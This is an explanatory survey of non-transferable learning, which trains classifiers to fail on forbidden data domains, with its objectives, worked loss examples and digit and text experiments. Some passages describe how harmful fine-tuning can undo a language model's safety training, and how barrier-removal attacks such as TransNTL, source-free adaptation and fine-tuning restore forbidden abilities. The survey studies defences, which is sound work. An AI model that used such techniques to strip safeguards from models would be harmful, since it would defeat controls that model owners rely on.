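# Robust non-transferable learning: methods, benchmark, attacks and measures of robustness

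## What non-transferable learning is

Non-transferable learning (NTL) trains a machine-learning model to work on one kind of data and fail on another, with the model's owner choosing both. Most research on training has the opposite aim, since engineers usually want a model to handle data it has never seen. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) argued that an owner may not want a model to work so widely, because a good model is expensive to make and anyone who copies or licenses it can use it on whatever data they like. The paper proposed training the model so that abilities learned on the permitted data do not carry over to the forbidden data.

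Building such a barrier is a separate problem from keeping it in place once someone else has the model and wants to remove the barrier. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025), the first survey of the field, calls the second problem "often-overlooked". Most of the evidence on both problems comes from image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

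### Domains, and why ability carries over

A domain is a body of data with a common origin and therefore a common look. Two domains can pose the same task but differ in other ways, and this difference is called domain shift. For example, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 are two collections of labelled photographs that researchers use to test classifiers. Each has ten classes, and they share nine: planes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, horses, ships and trucks. The tenth class is frogs in CIFAR-10 and monkeys in STL-10, so French, Mackiewicz and Fisher (2017), in *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation*, dropped both classes before comparing the two collections.

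CIFAR-10 and STL-10 both include ships, but their images differ in size and source. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, taken from a larger collection called 80 million tiny images. Stanford University's STL-10 page gives a size of 96 by 96 pixels and far fewer labelled examples per class, and TensorFlow's dataset catalogue traces the images to ImageNet. French and colleagues shrank the STL-10 images to CIFAR-10's size, which removes the difference in resolution but not the differences in how the two sets were collected.

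French and colleagues then trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on STL-10. It got 72.84% right, where guessing among nine classes would score about 11%. A classifier trained on STL-10 scored 51.88% on CIFAR-10. On STL-10 itself it scored only 67.75%, probably because that dataset has so few labelled training images. The CIFAR-10 model therefore classified STL-10 pictures better than the model trained on STL-10 did, so an owner who meant to license it for CIFAR-10 pictures alone has also given users a useful STL-10 classifier.

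Wang and colleagues explain this by treating an image as the joint product of its label and a "nuisance", meaning everything about the picture that has no bearing on the label, including which collection it came from. Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps to predict the label. Some of those features, such as the outline of a wing, hold in both collections, while others depend on quirks of the training images. Only the first kind carries over, which explains the partial success. In textbook theory, a representation is better the less it depends on the nuisance. NTL instead makes the model's internal features depend on which domain an image belongs to.

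### Two goals and one formula

The permitted data are called the source domain, and the forbidden data are called the target domain. The terms come from research on domain adaptation, where the model is meant to do well on the target domain, whereas in NTL it should do badly there. Source accuracy (SA) is the percentage of correct predictions on source test data, and it should stay at the level ordinary training would give. Target accuracy (TA) is the percentage of correct predictions on target test data, and it should fall, ideally to the level of guessing.

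SA and TA need to be considered together, because a network that outputs noise has a low TA and an ordinary classifier has a high SA. The natural baseline is a supervised reference model, the same network trained normally on the source domain with no barrier. For CIFAR-10 and STL-10, Hong and colleagues measured an SA of 88.2% and a TA of 65.7% for that model. A successful barrier would leave SA almost unchanged and lower TA by fifty points or more.

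Hong and colleagues write the general training objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\Big\{\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_s,y_s)\sim D_s}\big[L_{\text{src}}(f_\theta(x_s),y_s)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_t,y_t)\sim D_t}\big[L_{\text{tgt}}(f_\theta(x_t),y_t)\big]\Big\}$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network, and $\theta$ is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The pair $(x_s,y_s)$ is an input and its correct label from the source data $D_s$, $(x_t,y_t)$ is the same for the target data $D_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such pairs. $L_{\text{src}}$ and $L_{\text{tgt}}$ are loss functions, which give larger values for worse predictions. The trainer picks the positive number $\lambda$, which sets how much the second average counts relative to the first.

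Training changes $\theta$ in small steps that each lower the whole expression. The first average shrinks as the network gets more source images right. The target loss is subtracted, so the same steps also push the network towards mistakes on target images. With $\lambda$ at zero, this is ordinary supervised training. A large $\lambda$ pushes the network harder towards mistakes on the target domain but may reduce SA, because both domains share the same weights.

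Because the target term is subtracted, it can outweigh the source term during training. A common loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss is about 0.1 at $p=0.9$ and 4.6 at $p=0.01$, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Wang and colleagues therefore capped the target term in the original NTL method.

The formula also assumes that both domains use the same labels, an assumption that a few later methods drop. A more serious limitation for robustness is that it measures the target loss only at the owner's final weights, and not at weights that someone else might reach by training the model further. A network can satisfy the objective very well even if a small change to its weights would make it work on the target domain again.

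### With and without the forbidden data

In target-specified NTL, the owner has examples of the forbidden data during training. For example, the owner of a CIFAR-10 classifier who wants to stop it from working on STL-10 images can collect some of those images, use them as $D_t$ and apply the formula directly. Wang and colleagues depict the resulting model as performing well across the same wide area as an ordinary model, except for one region.

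Source-only NTL is for model owners who cannot specify or obtain the forbidden data. The aim is for the model to fail on everything except the source domain. Since no $D_t$ is available, the trainer creates a substitute target domain, typically by generating or distorting variants of the source images.

Source-only NTL aims to make a model fail on every domain except the source, without using target-domain data in training. It is also harder to check. A tester can measure TA on the one domain where a target-specified model should fail, but can test a source-only model on only a sample of the domains outside the source.

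### Three uses

What NTL is good for depends on which data the owner casts as source and which as target.

For ownership verification, the source domain consists of ordinary images, and the target domain consists of the same images with a faint pattern that only the owner knows. Wang and colleagues used a simple pattern, raising the red value of every pixel whose row or column number is even. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary classifier scored 89.2% on clean images and 81.7% on patterned ones, while the NTL model scored 88.9% and 14.8%. An owner who suspects that a rival's service runs on a stolen copy can send it both versions of some images and check for a similar drop in accuracy. Wang and colleagues did not try to make the pattern unique or hard to forge, although a real ownership dispute would probably depend on those properties.

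Authorisation swaps the roles, so images that carry the pattern form the source domain. The target domain contains the same images without the pattern, along with generated variants with and without it. Earlier protection schemes locked a model with a secret key, which controls who can run it but not what data they run it on. Wang and colleagues wanted to restrict the data a model works on instead. Their example is a company that trains a recommendation system on data from adults and wants it to be useless for teenagers.

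In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the model's accuracy was 85.9% on images with the authorisation pattern and 11.5% on CIFAR-10 images without it. Its accuracy on STL-10 images with the pattern was still 42.3%, about four times the rate of guessing, although they count that as poor performance, and it would be for a paying customer. The pattern seems to have restored some of the transfer that the training was meant to remove. An authorisation pattern also has to stay secret, because anyone who learns it can add it to their own images.

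The third use concerns fine-tuning, which is further training of a trained model on new and usually much smaller data. Companies that offer large language models let customers fine-tune them on their own data. Harmful examples in that data, whether included deliberately or accidentally, can undo the safety training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues propose treating the safety-training data as the source domain and the harmful data as the target domain, and they say any existing NTL method could be used for this.

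That claim goes beyond their evidence, since all the experiments in the survey use images. The analogy is also weaker than it looks, because ownership verification and authorisation involve giving forbidden data to a finished model as inputs, while harmful fine-tuning trains the model on those data and changes its weights. The general objective doesn't cover that case.

NTL differs from machine unlearning. Unlearning aims to make a model behave as though it had never seen certain training examples, while NTL aims to stop a model from extending what it knows to a domain or task, whether or not that domain appeared in its training. For example, a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 has no STL-10 pictures to forget, yet it recognises most of them. Target-specified NTL even adds the forbidden data to the training set to teach the model to get them wrong. The two fields overlap in language model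 safety, where Hong and colleagues see unlearning as concentrating on removing harmful knowledge and NTL on preventing harmful or unauthorised fine-tuning.

### What an attacker may have

Whether a barrier holds depends on what the person trying to remove it can do with the model. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can inspect, alter and fine-tune the network. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. A commercial fine-tuning service falls somewhere between, because the customer chooses the training data but never sees the weights. Hong and colleagues define robustness for the white-box case. In their survey, it is an open question whether someone who cannot retrain the model might still get past the barrier.

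The data an attacker holds matter as much as the attacker's access to the model. Any legitimate user has some source data, and these can be enough to break the barrier even though they contain no examples of what it is supposed to block. Hong and colleagues report that an attack designed for the purpose destroyed the barrier in earlier NTL models with less than a tenth of the source data.

The obvious attack with labelled target data is to fine-tune the model on the forbidden task until it works. Hong and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that the attacker has such data, because labels take effort to produce and someone with enough of them could train a model from scratch. But an attacker with a modest number of labels can still have good reason to want someone else's model. STL-10 comes with several thousand labelled images, and the borrowed CIFAR-10 classifier still beat the one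 trained on STL-10 itself.

Unlabelled target data are easier to collect than labelled data, since photographs alone are enough. Source-free domain adaptation (SFDA) is a family of techniques, developed for benign purposes, that adapt a trained model to a new domain using only unlabelled data from that domain and no source data. In 2021 Wang and colleagues expected SFDA to be ineffective on an NTL model, and even described NTL as a kind of attack on SFDA. Four years later Hong and colleagues tested this and found that some SFDA methods restore part of the lost target accuracy.

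The original method appeared as a preprint in 2021 and at the ICLR conference in 2022, and a version for text classifiers followed the same year. New methods for images came out in 2023 and 2024. SOPHON, a method built to withstand fine-tuning on forbidden data, and TransNTL, the source-data attack just described, also appeared in 2024. Hong and colleagues published their survey in 2025 together with NTLBench, the first benchmark to put several NTL methods through the same attacks. Of the eleven earlier works in their overview, four had tested a barrier against an attacker with source data, three had tested one against an attacker with target data, and none had tested both.

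## Building the barrier when the forbidden data are known in advance

The general NTL objective rewards a network for getting target data wrong, but it leaves the designer several choices. The mistakes can start in the classifier at the top of the network or in the features underneath it. Training can drive predictions away from the right label or towards a chosen wrong one. Some methods need labels for the target data, and one can do without the source data. Hong and colleagues sorted the field along these lines. Their classification, without the attack TransNTL, looks like this:

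| Method | Data and task | Labels in the two domains | Target data | Source data | Barrier acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original NTL method (2022) | Images, classification | Same | Labelled | Needed | Features and outputs |
| UNTL (2022) | Text, classification | Same | Unlabelled | Needed | Features |
| CUTI-domain (2023) | Images, classification | Same | Labelled | Needed | Outputs |
| DSO (2023) | Images, classification | Same | Unlabelled | Needed | Outputs |
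| H-NTL (2024) | Images, classification | Same | Labelled | Needed | Outputs |
| MAP (2024) | Images, classification | Same | Unlabelled | Not needed | Outputs |
| CUPI-domain (2024) | Images, classification | Same | Labelled | Needed | Outputs |
| ArchLock (2024) | Images, several tasks | Different | Labelled | Needed | Outputs |
| SOPHON (2024) | Images, classification and generation | Different | Labelled | Needed | Outputs |
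| NTP (2024) | Images, classification | Same | Labelled | Needed | Features and outputs |

A network's lower layers turn an input into numbers called features, and the classifier on top turns those features into outputs, which are class probabilities. When the labels differ, the target task can have its own classes. ArchLock, SOPHON and non-transferable pruning (NTP) are designed to resist later training on forbidden data, which is a harder goal than low target accuracy in the finished model.

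The other seven methods were published between 2021 and 2024, before any shared benchmark existed. Their accuracy figures are self-reported, and the supervised baselines differ from paper to paper.

### The original loss, term by term

Wang and colleagues split the network into a feature extractor $\Phi$ and a classifier $\Omega$, and they trained both with this loss:

$$L_{\text{ntl}} = L_S-\min\big(\beta,\;\alpha\cdot L_A\cdot L_{\text{dis}}\big),\qquad L_{\text{dis}}=\min\big(\beta',\;\alpha'\cdot \mathrm{MMD}\big)$$

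$L_S$ is the prediction error on source images, and $L_A$ is the error on target images. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between the two domains' features. In the experiments, the scaling factors $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ were both 0.1, and the caps $\beta$ and $\beta'$ were both 1.0.

Both error terms are averages of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a label $y$ and a prediction $p$ over a list of classes, it is

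$$D_{KL}(y\,\|\,p)=\sum_i y_i\log\frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

A label puts all its probability on one class, so every other term in the sum is zero and the divergence reduces to $-\log p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship, and a photograph shows a cat. A prediction of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 gives a divergence of $-\log 0.70$, or about 0.36. A prediction of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80 gives about 3.00.

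Wang and colleagues write the two distributions in the opposite order. Taken literally, their formula would divide by the label's zeros and make the loss infinite for almost any prediction. PyTorch, the software library they used, takes the prediction as its first argument but computes the sum shown above, which probably explains their notation.

MMD compares two clouds of feature vectors. With $z$ and $z'$ standing for the features of two images, the version in the paper is

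$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim S}\big[e^{-\|z-z'\|^2}\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim S,\,z'\sim T}\big[e^{-\|z-z'\|^2}\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim T}\big[e^{-\|z-z'\|^2}\big]$$

where $S$ is the source domain and $T$ the target domain. The exponential is 1 when two feature vectors coincide and close to 0 when they are far apart. The first and last averages are therefore high when each domain forms a tight cluster, and the middle one is high when the two domains overlap.

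Suppose each image has a single feature, with values 0 and 1 for two source images and 1 and 2 for two target images. The kernel averages 0.684 over all pairs within each domain, including each image paired with itself, and 0.439 over pairs across the domains. The MMD is then $0.684-2(0.439)+0.684$, or about 0.49. If the target values move to 5 and 6, the cross-domain average drops almost to zero and the MMD rises to 1.37. Moving them to 10 and 11 changes almost nothing, because the MMD levels off once the domains no longer overlap. It can never exceed 2.

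Suppose the bad cat prediction, with its error of 3.00, is typical of the target domain, and the MMD is 1.37. Then $L_{\text{dis}}$ is 0.137, and training subtracts $0.1\times3.00\times0.137$, or about 0.04, from the loss. If the two domains had identical features, the MMD would be zero and so would the subtracted term, however wrong the predictions were. Because the error is multiplied by $L_{\text{dis}}$, wrong answers on target images reduce the loss only slightly until the network also separates their features from those of source images.

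Wang and colleagues wanted both terms because raising the target error alone might change only the classifier, leaving the features of the two domains much alike. Someone with a few labelled target images could then repair the classifier by fine-tuning it. The feature term was already meant to guard against this.

The theory behind the loss concerns mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. The aim is to increase $I(z;n)$, where $z$ is the features and $n$ is the nuisance, here the domain an image comes from. Because the network computes its features from the image $x$ alone, they cannot hold more information about the label $y$ and the domain together than they hold about the image. From this Wang and colleagues derive

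$$I(z;x)-I(z;y\,|\,n)\;\ge\;I(z;n)$$

They argue that a larger target error reduces the second quantity on the left and so raises the left side as a whole. But the left side is only an upper bound on $I(z;n)$, so raising it need not raise $I(z;n)$. To close this gap, they offer a further theorem that $I(z;n)$ grows as the MMD grows towards its limit, provided that both domains have equally many samples, spread symmetrically around their centres. Real features need not be symmetrical, so they also checked directly, using a separate classifier to estimate $I(z;n)$ during training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The estimate increased.

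The method needed labelled images from both domains, and the experiments used 8,000 from each. Wang and colleagues (2021) reported the largest drop in TA, from 97.0% to 11.7%, for a network trained on MNIST-M, which places the MNIST digits on varied backgrounds, with plain MNIST as the target domain. SA fell from 91.3% to 89.2%.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, point out that an NTL network often assigns the whole target domain to one class, and that chance decides which class it is. In a ten-class task with equally many test images of each class, this gives a TA of exactly 10%, the same as the accuracy expected from random guessing. They also change the loss so that it doesn't need target labels, by comparing the network's outputs on target images with its outputs on source images. An optional term trains the network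 to assign all target images to a class that the trainer chooses.

### Replacing a maximum with a minimum

Six of the ten methods in the table raise the error on target outputs, which has no upper limit. This causes a problem that is easiest to see in the size of each training step. A classifier computes a raw score for every class and converts the scores to probabilities. When the correct class has probability $p$, the slope of the loss $-\log p$ with respect to that class's score is $p-1$. Training on source images lowers the loss, so $p$ approaches 1 and the slope approaches zero. A source image that the network already classifies well therefore has almost no further influence on training.

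On target images, training raises the loss instead, so $p$ approaches 0 and the slope approaches $-1$, its largest magnitude. A target image that the network already gets badly wrong therefore still produces a strong gradient, which drives the scores further apart and changes weights that the source task also uses. The target term does not converge unless it is limited in some way.

The caps in the original NTL method are such a limit. Once the target term exceeds $\beta$, the minimum returns the constant $\beta$, the slope becomes zero and the target images no longer affect the weight updates. With the published formula and settings, this limit is hard to reach. The MMD cannot exceed 2, so $L_{\text{dis}}$ cannot exceed 0.2 and never reaches its own cap of 1.0, and the average target error would have to reach 50 before the outer cap applied. Code that sums several kernels would reach the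 limit sooner. At ordinary error levels, the small scaling factors probably restrain the target term more than the caps do.

Hong and colleagues call an objective "untargeted" if it only drives the network away from something, and "targeted" if it gives the network a definite goal. The terms describe the training goal, not whether the target domain is known. Following the SOPHON paper, they warn that untargeted objectives may fail to converge, and they write that targeted ones always converge better.

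Wang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.50 with STL-10 as the source and CIFAR-10 as the target. The barrier formed at every setting, with TA between 8.7% and 12.2%. SA, the accuracy on the permitted task, fell from 88.0% at the smallest value of $\alpha$ to 83.0% at the largest.

DSO, a method from 2023, has the simplest targeted objective. It uses a fixed rule, such as adding one to the class number, to replace each target image's correct label with a wrong one, and trains the network to predict the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, this rule teaches the network to call a plane (class 0) a car (class 1) and a car a bird (class 2), with the last class presumably wrapping around to the first. The loss is again a KL divergence, but now training minimises it. It can't go below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the network learns the wrong labels.

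The survey lists DSO as needing no target labels, which seems odd because DSO's rule starts from the correct label. The survey's table defines the new label as the source label plus one. That would make sense if the forbidden images are altered copies of source images, because each copy would inherit its original's label and need no separate labeling.

A fixed rule can be reversed, and accuracy does not show this. A network that had learned the rule perfectly would have a TA of zero but would still recognise every target image, so a user who noticed the pattern could recover the correct labels by subtracting one from each answer. A TA far below chance is therefore no better than one at chance, and may be worse. DSO is not among the five methods in NTLBench, so the benchmark does not show how it compares with them.

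H-NTL, published in 2024, replaces a fixed rule with a training goal that should contain no information about the right answer. It treats an image as a combination of content, which determines the class, and style, which is everything about how the image looks. The first stage trains a model to separate the two using variational inference, a technique for estimating hidden causes from the data they produce. This stage also produces a function that makes a prediction from style alone. In the main stage, the network learns the correct labels for source images and learns to reproduce the style function's predictions for target images. Training minimises both errors, so neither can grow without limit.

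H-NTL assumes that style is roughly independent of content, as Hong and colleagues state. This is not always true of photographs. Ships usually appear on water and planes against sky, so if blue backgrounds count as style, predictions from style alone will be better than guessing, and some ability will carry over to the target domain. According to the survey's table, H-NTL also needs labelled target images, so its advantage is in the form of its objective, not in the data it requires. It is one of the five methods that NTLBench compares.

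### Separating texts without target labels

Labels for the forbidden data are a burden on the owner as well as on an attacker. UNTL, which Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*, developed for text, requires none. It leaves the target outputs alone and acts only on features, so the training needs to know which domain a text comes from but not what the right answer is. The features come from BERT, a language model that converts a passage into a list of numbers. The loss is

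$$L_{\text{UNTL}}=L_{CE}+\beta\cdot L_{DC}-\lambda\cdot\min(c,\mathrm{MMD})$$

$L_{CE}$ is the ordinary classification error on labelled source texts, and the last term rewards distance between the two domains' features up to a cap $c$. $L_{DC}$ is the error of a second, small classifier that predicts a text's domain from its features. Training adjusts both this classifier and BERT to lower $L_{DC}$, so BERT learns features that make the domains easy to tell apart. This reverses a well-known domain adaptation technique, which trains the feature extractor to increase the domain classifier's error. The objective is also targeted, because the domain label gives training an error to minimise.

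Zeng and Lu tested UNTL on five genres of MultiNLI, treating each as a separate domain. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The biggest drop came with travel writing as the source and government documents as the target, where TA fell from 80.4% to 34.6%, close to the 33.3% that guessing gives. SA fell only from 79.3% to 78.9%. They also ran the original NTL method on this pair with target labels, and TA was 35.1%, so the labels seem to have added nothing on this task.

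They also removed each feature term in turn, averaging the results over pairs of genres. With both terms, SA was 77.4% and TA was 35.3%. Removing MMD raised TA to 43.1%. Removing the domain classifier left TA almost unchanged at 35.5% but lowered SA to 74.0%. Of the two terms, MMD therefore did more to block the forbidden task, while the classifier mainly protected the permitted one. Zeng and Lu had introduced the classifier for a somewhat different purpose, to sharpen the boundary between the domains.

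Zeng and Lu's theoretical argument has the same gap as the first inequality of Wang and colleagues. A standard result in domain adaptation is that the target error is at most the source error, plus half of a measure of the divergence between the domains, plus a constant. UNTL increases the divergence, which raises this upper limit, but the target error can stay small even when the limit is high. Zeng and Lu treat the increase in target error as a hypothesis and support it with experiments.

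As with the original method, the trained network tends to give every target text the same label. Zeng and Lu warn that this could make a working barrier look like a failure. If most texts in the target domain had that label, TA would be high even though the network assigned the label regardless of what the texts said.

UNTL can also restore accuracy on the target domain for selected users. Zeng and Lu imagine a service where regular customers may query only some of the data and members may query all of it. Training two models would take twice the resources, so members instead receive a secret key, and the network is trained to treat target texts with the key as if they were source texts. The key can be a fixed, deliberately ungrammatical sentence placed before the input, or an adapter, a small trained module that transforms the input's numerical representation before BERT processes it. With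 travel as source and government as target, the sentence raised TA from 34.1% to 77.7%, and the adapter raised it from 34.4% to 79.2%.

The adapter has 99,000 parameters, about 0.09% of BERT's size, yet it brings accuracy close to the 80.4% that a model without a barrier reaches. Nearly all of the target ability must therefore still be available inside the protected network. Zeng and Lu trained the network and the key together, so the result doesn't show how easily an outsider could build a working key. But it is evidence against the idea that a low TA means the model has lost the ability.

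### Isolation domains made from mixed styles

In *Model Barrier*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised two objections to the original NTL method. Its MMD term uses a limited set of samples and can miss outliers, so the network may still recognize some images just outside the source domain. The term also ignores classes when it compares the domains, which they thought would harm recognition on the source domain. Their alternative is the compact un-transferable isolation domain, or CUTI-domain, an artificial set of examples placed between the two real domains. The network must also fail on these examples.

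The construction relies on an idea from image style transfer. Inside an image network, each layer produces a set of channels, every one of which responds to a particular pattern across the picture. The average and the spread of the values in a channel capture much of an image's style, such as its texture and brightness, while the arrangement of the values captures what is in the image. The isolation domain starts as a copy of the labelled target images. At each of five stages in the network, a small module then changes their features $f_i$ using the average $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ of the source features at the same stage:

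$$f_i\;\leftarrow\;f_i\otimes \mathrm{Conv}(\sigma)\;\oplus\;\mathrm{Conv}(\mu)$$

Here $\otimes$ and $\oplus$ are channel-wise multiplication and addition, and Conv is a small learned layer that mixes the channels. The result has the content of a target image and a style closer to the source's.

Training alternates between two losses, both of which lower the KL error on source images. The loss used in even-numbered passes through the data also raises the error on the isolation domain, while the one used in odd-numbered passes raises it on the real target images. The published loss has no cap. Isolation examples resemble the source domain in style, so making the network fail on them should restrict its competence more closely to the permitted data.

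The 2023 paper reports results for four digit datasets: MNIST, MNIST-M, USPS (digits from American envelopes) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs). Averaged over all pairs, TA fell by 55.94 points and SA by 0.13. The paper compares this with the original NTL method, which lowered TA by an average of 46.48 points and SA by 1.30.

That comparison overstates CUTI-domain's advantage. The paper took its figures for the original method from the earlier publication, where the supervised reference models transferred less well to begin with. For example, the reference model trained on MNIST scored 98.0% on USPS in the CUTI-domain experiments and 86.4% in the original ones. Over the twelve pairs, average TA fell from 64.0% to 8.1% in the newer paper and from 58.4% to 11.9% in the older one. So about 5.6 points of the 9.5-point lead come from the higher starting level, and only 3.8 from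 a lower final accuracy. Both final values are close to the 10% that guessing would give. The smaller loss of SA may be the more useful improvement, though that comparison also mixes two sets of experiments.

A later experiment in *Model Barrier* compared the alternating loss with simpler versions on three pairs of domains. One version only raised the error on real target images and used no isolation domain. The alternating loss produced the lowest TA each time, but the differences were fairly small. Much of the effect apparently comes from the plain subtraction in the general NTL objective, which raises the question of how much the isolation domain adds.

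*Say No to Freeloader* (2024) extended the design to CUPI-domain (compact un-transferable pyramid isolation domain). One change is that CUPI-domain removes the features' existing style before applying the source style, whereas CUTI-domain applies the source style on top of the existing one. For example, say one channel of a target image has the values 2, 4 and 6, the source style has an average of 10 and a spread of 2, and the learned layer has no effect. CUTI-domain multiplies the values by 2 and adds 10, giving 14, 18 and 22, which average 18. CUPI-domain removes the old average and spread first, giving about 7.6, 10 and 12.4, which have the source's average and spread. In practice, the learned layer in CUTI-domain could correct some of the mismatch.

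The other main addition is a pair of memory banks, which store labelled features from several levels of the network and update them during training. The banks give a steadier estimate of what a class or style looks like than a small batch of images does. Like its predecessor, CUPI-domain needs labelled target images, and it raises the error on them.

Digit images leave little room to improve on CUTI-domain, which had already reduced TA to about 8% while lowering SA by 0.13 points. A better test of CUPI-domain would use harder images or include an attacker.

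### Pruning a finished model without its source data

All the methods so far train the network on source data. An owner may no longer have those data, or privacy rules may forbid reusing them. Retraining is also wasteful when the owner learns only later which domain to forbid. *MAP* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from a trained model and removes some of its weights.

Research on pruning, which means deleting weights from a network, has found that a large network can contain a much smaller one that performs as well. Peng and colleagues hypothesize that a well-trained network also contains a smaller network that keeps the full network's accuracy on the source domain but does much worse on the target domain. If so, the weights deleted to obtain the smaller network are the ones that enabled transfer to the target domain.

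To find them, MAP (for "mask pruning") freezes all the weights and learns a binary mask, a list with a one for every weight to keep and a zero for every weight to remove. In the version that works without source data, the mask minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'_s}\big[D_{KL}\big(f_M(x'_s)\,\|\,f(x'_s)\big)\big]\;-\;\min\Big\{\beta,\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x_t}\big[D_{KL}\big(f_M(x_t)\,\|\,\hat y_t\big)\big]\Big\}$$

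Here $f$ is the original network and $f_M$ is that network with the mask applied. The first term keeps their outputs in agreement on synthetic source images $x'_s$. The second pushes the masked network's output away from a substitute label $\hat y_t$ on each real target image $x_t$. Peng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and $\beta$ to 1.0, the same values as in the original NTL method.

The synthetic images come from two generators, which are networks that turn random noise into pictures. One learns to produce new images that the original network classifies with high confidence, on the assumption that such images resemble that network's training data. The other reproduces earlier synthetic images so that the mask doesn't lose what it has already learned to preserve. If the original network classifies a target image with high confidence, MAP uses that prediction as the substitute label.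 Otherwise, it uses the average of the network's predictions over several altered copies of the image.

Some substitute labels will be wrong, but this matters less than it would in ordinary training because the purpose is to stop the network from giving the answer it would otherwise have given. Pushing it away from a correct answer lowers TA. If the original answer was wrong, the masked network may occasionally predict the right class instead, which weakens the barrier slightly.

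Peng and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results in 2024 for this version and two others. This version needs examples from the forbidden domain but not their labels. The second uses real source data and needs labeled examples from the forbidden domain. The third uses no real data from either domain and replaces the forbidden examples with synthetic ones.

Pruning the weights that support the target domain seems more permanent than retraining, but only if the owner deletes those weights before shipping the network. Anyone who receives the original weights and a separate mask can discard the mask. Even after deletion, an attacker with white-box access can set the missing weights to new values and train them. Hong and colleagues record no tests against attackers with source or target data in the original papers on MAP, UNTL, DSO and H-NTL.

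## Building the barrier when only the permitted data are known

Source-only NTL has no target data for the second term of the general objective. The methods that Hong and colleagues review all make stand-in target data from the source data, then apply a target-specified loss.

Useful stand-ins keep the content of the source images but change their appearance by varying amounts. Random noise may not work as a stand-in, because a network could learn to fail on it and still recognise digits in an unfamiliar style. The hope is that a network that fails on images slightly different from the source will also fail on very different ones.

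### Generated images at set distances

Wang and colleagues made their stand-ins with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise and a class label into an image. The discriminator judges whether an image is real and which class it shows. Once the generator imitates the source domain well, they freeze the discriminator and train the generator further to minimise

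$$-\min\big\{d,\;\mathrm{MMD}\big(D_z(x),\,D_z(G(\text{noise},y))\big)\big\}\;+\;\mathrm{CE}\big(D_m(G(\text{noise},y)),\,y\big)$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $D_z$ and $D_m$ give the discriminator's features and predicted class for an image, and CE is cross-entropy, a measure of classification error. The first term rewards the generator for moving its images away from the source, but only until the MMD reaches $d$. The second term penalises images that the discriminator no longer assigns to the intended class, so a generated 7 should still look like a 7.

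The experiments used five short distances, with $d$ ranging from 0.1 to 0.5. In the earlier single-feature example, two clusters that shared a value had an MMD of 0.49, so even the furthest stand-ins probably overlap with the source.

Training tends to take the steepest route each time, so five distances might only produce five points along one line. To get other directions, Wang and colleagues copied the trained GAN and froze part of each copy's generator, which forces the remaining layers to change the images in another way. They divided the generator into as many parts as there are directions and froze one part for the first direction, two for the second, and so on. With the four directions they used, this rule would freeze the whole generator for the last one, so the code presumably works a little differently. Five distances and four directions give twenty sets of stand-in images.

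### Random styles, distortions and worst cases

*Say No to Freeloader* objects that the GAN's directions are fixed in advance. CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain therefore train on the GAN images together with images made with adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which restyles images in much the same way as the isolation domain. Adding Gaussian noise to the process produces random styles.

MAP, the pruning method, also uses a GAN. It adds a term that reduces the mutual information between synthetic and real source images, which makes the generator less likely to produce near-copies. Hong and colleagues say the term is meant to make the styles more distinct.

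H-NTL creates its target domain without a generator, by applying strong augmentation to the source images, such as blurring, sharpening and solarising (inverting the bright tones). This takes little computation and fits H-NTL's division of images into content and style, because the operations leave the content unchanged. But a fixed list of distortions covers only certain changes. Blurring can't turn a photograph into a line drawing, for example. A permitted user's blurred photograph also resembles the augmented images, so the method may reduce accuracy on slightly altered source data.

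DSO doesn't commit to particular stand-ins. It considers a whole set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions around the source and trains against the worst of them. In general form, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\,\mathcal{U}(D_s)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f_\theta(x),\,y+1)\big]$$

where $y+1$ is the deliberately wrong label. The maximum picks out the distribution $Q$ on which the network is worst at giving the wrong labels, which will often be one where it still gives the right ones. Training then works on that gap. The size of the set matters a great deal. If it is small, it leaves out most of the domains an owner might worry about, and if it reaches too close to the source, the objective conflicts with accuracy on the permitted data.

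### The digit experiments

Wang and colleagues tested their GAN-based version on five digit collections: MNIST, MNIST-M, USPS, SVHN and SYN-D, a synthetic set with noisy backgrounds. They used each collection in turn as the source, trained the model only on that collection and its stand-ins, and tested it on the other four.

TA fell most, from 97.0% to 14.7%, with MNIST-M as the source and MNIST as the unseen domain. SA for that pair fell from 91.3% to 89.1%. Over all twenty pairs, average TA was 54.1% for the supervised reference models and 13.3% for the source-only models. Training on the real target data had lowered it to 11.0%, so on digits the stand-ins worked almost as well as the real data. They also reduced SA slightly less, by 1.0 point on average compared with 1.3.

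Source-only training worked poorly for one pair of datasets. With SYN-D as the source, TA on MNIST fell only from 60.4% to 39.2%, whereas target-specified training had reduced it to 10.7%. The noisy backgrounds of SYN-D can't fully explain this, since MNIST-M also has varied backgrounds and its barrier against MNIST held. An owner of the SYN-D model would have had no warning, because finding the weakness required labelled MNIST images, which a source-only owner doesn't have.

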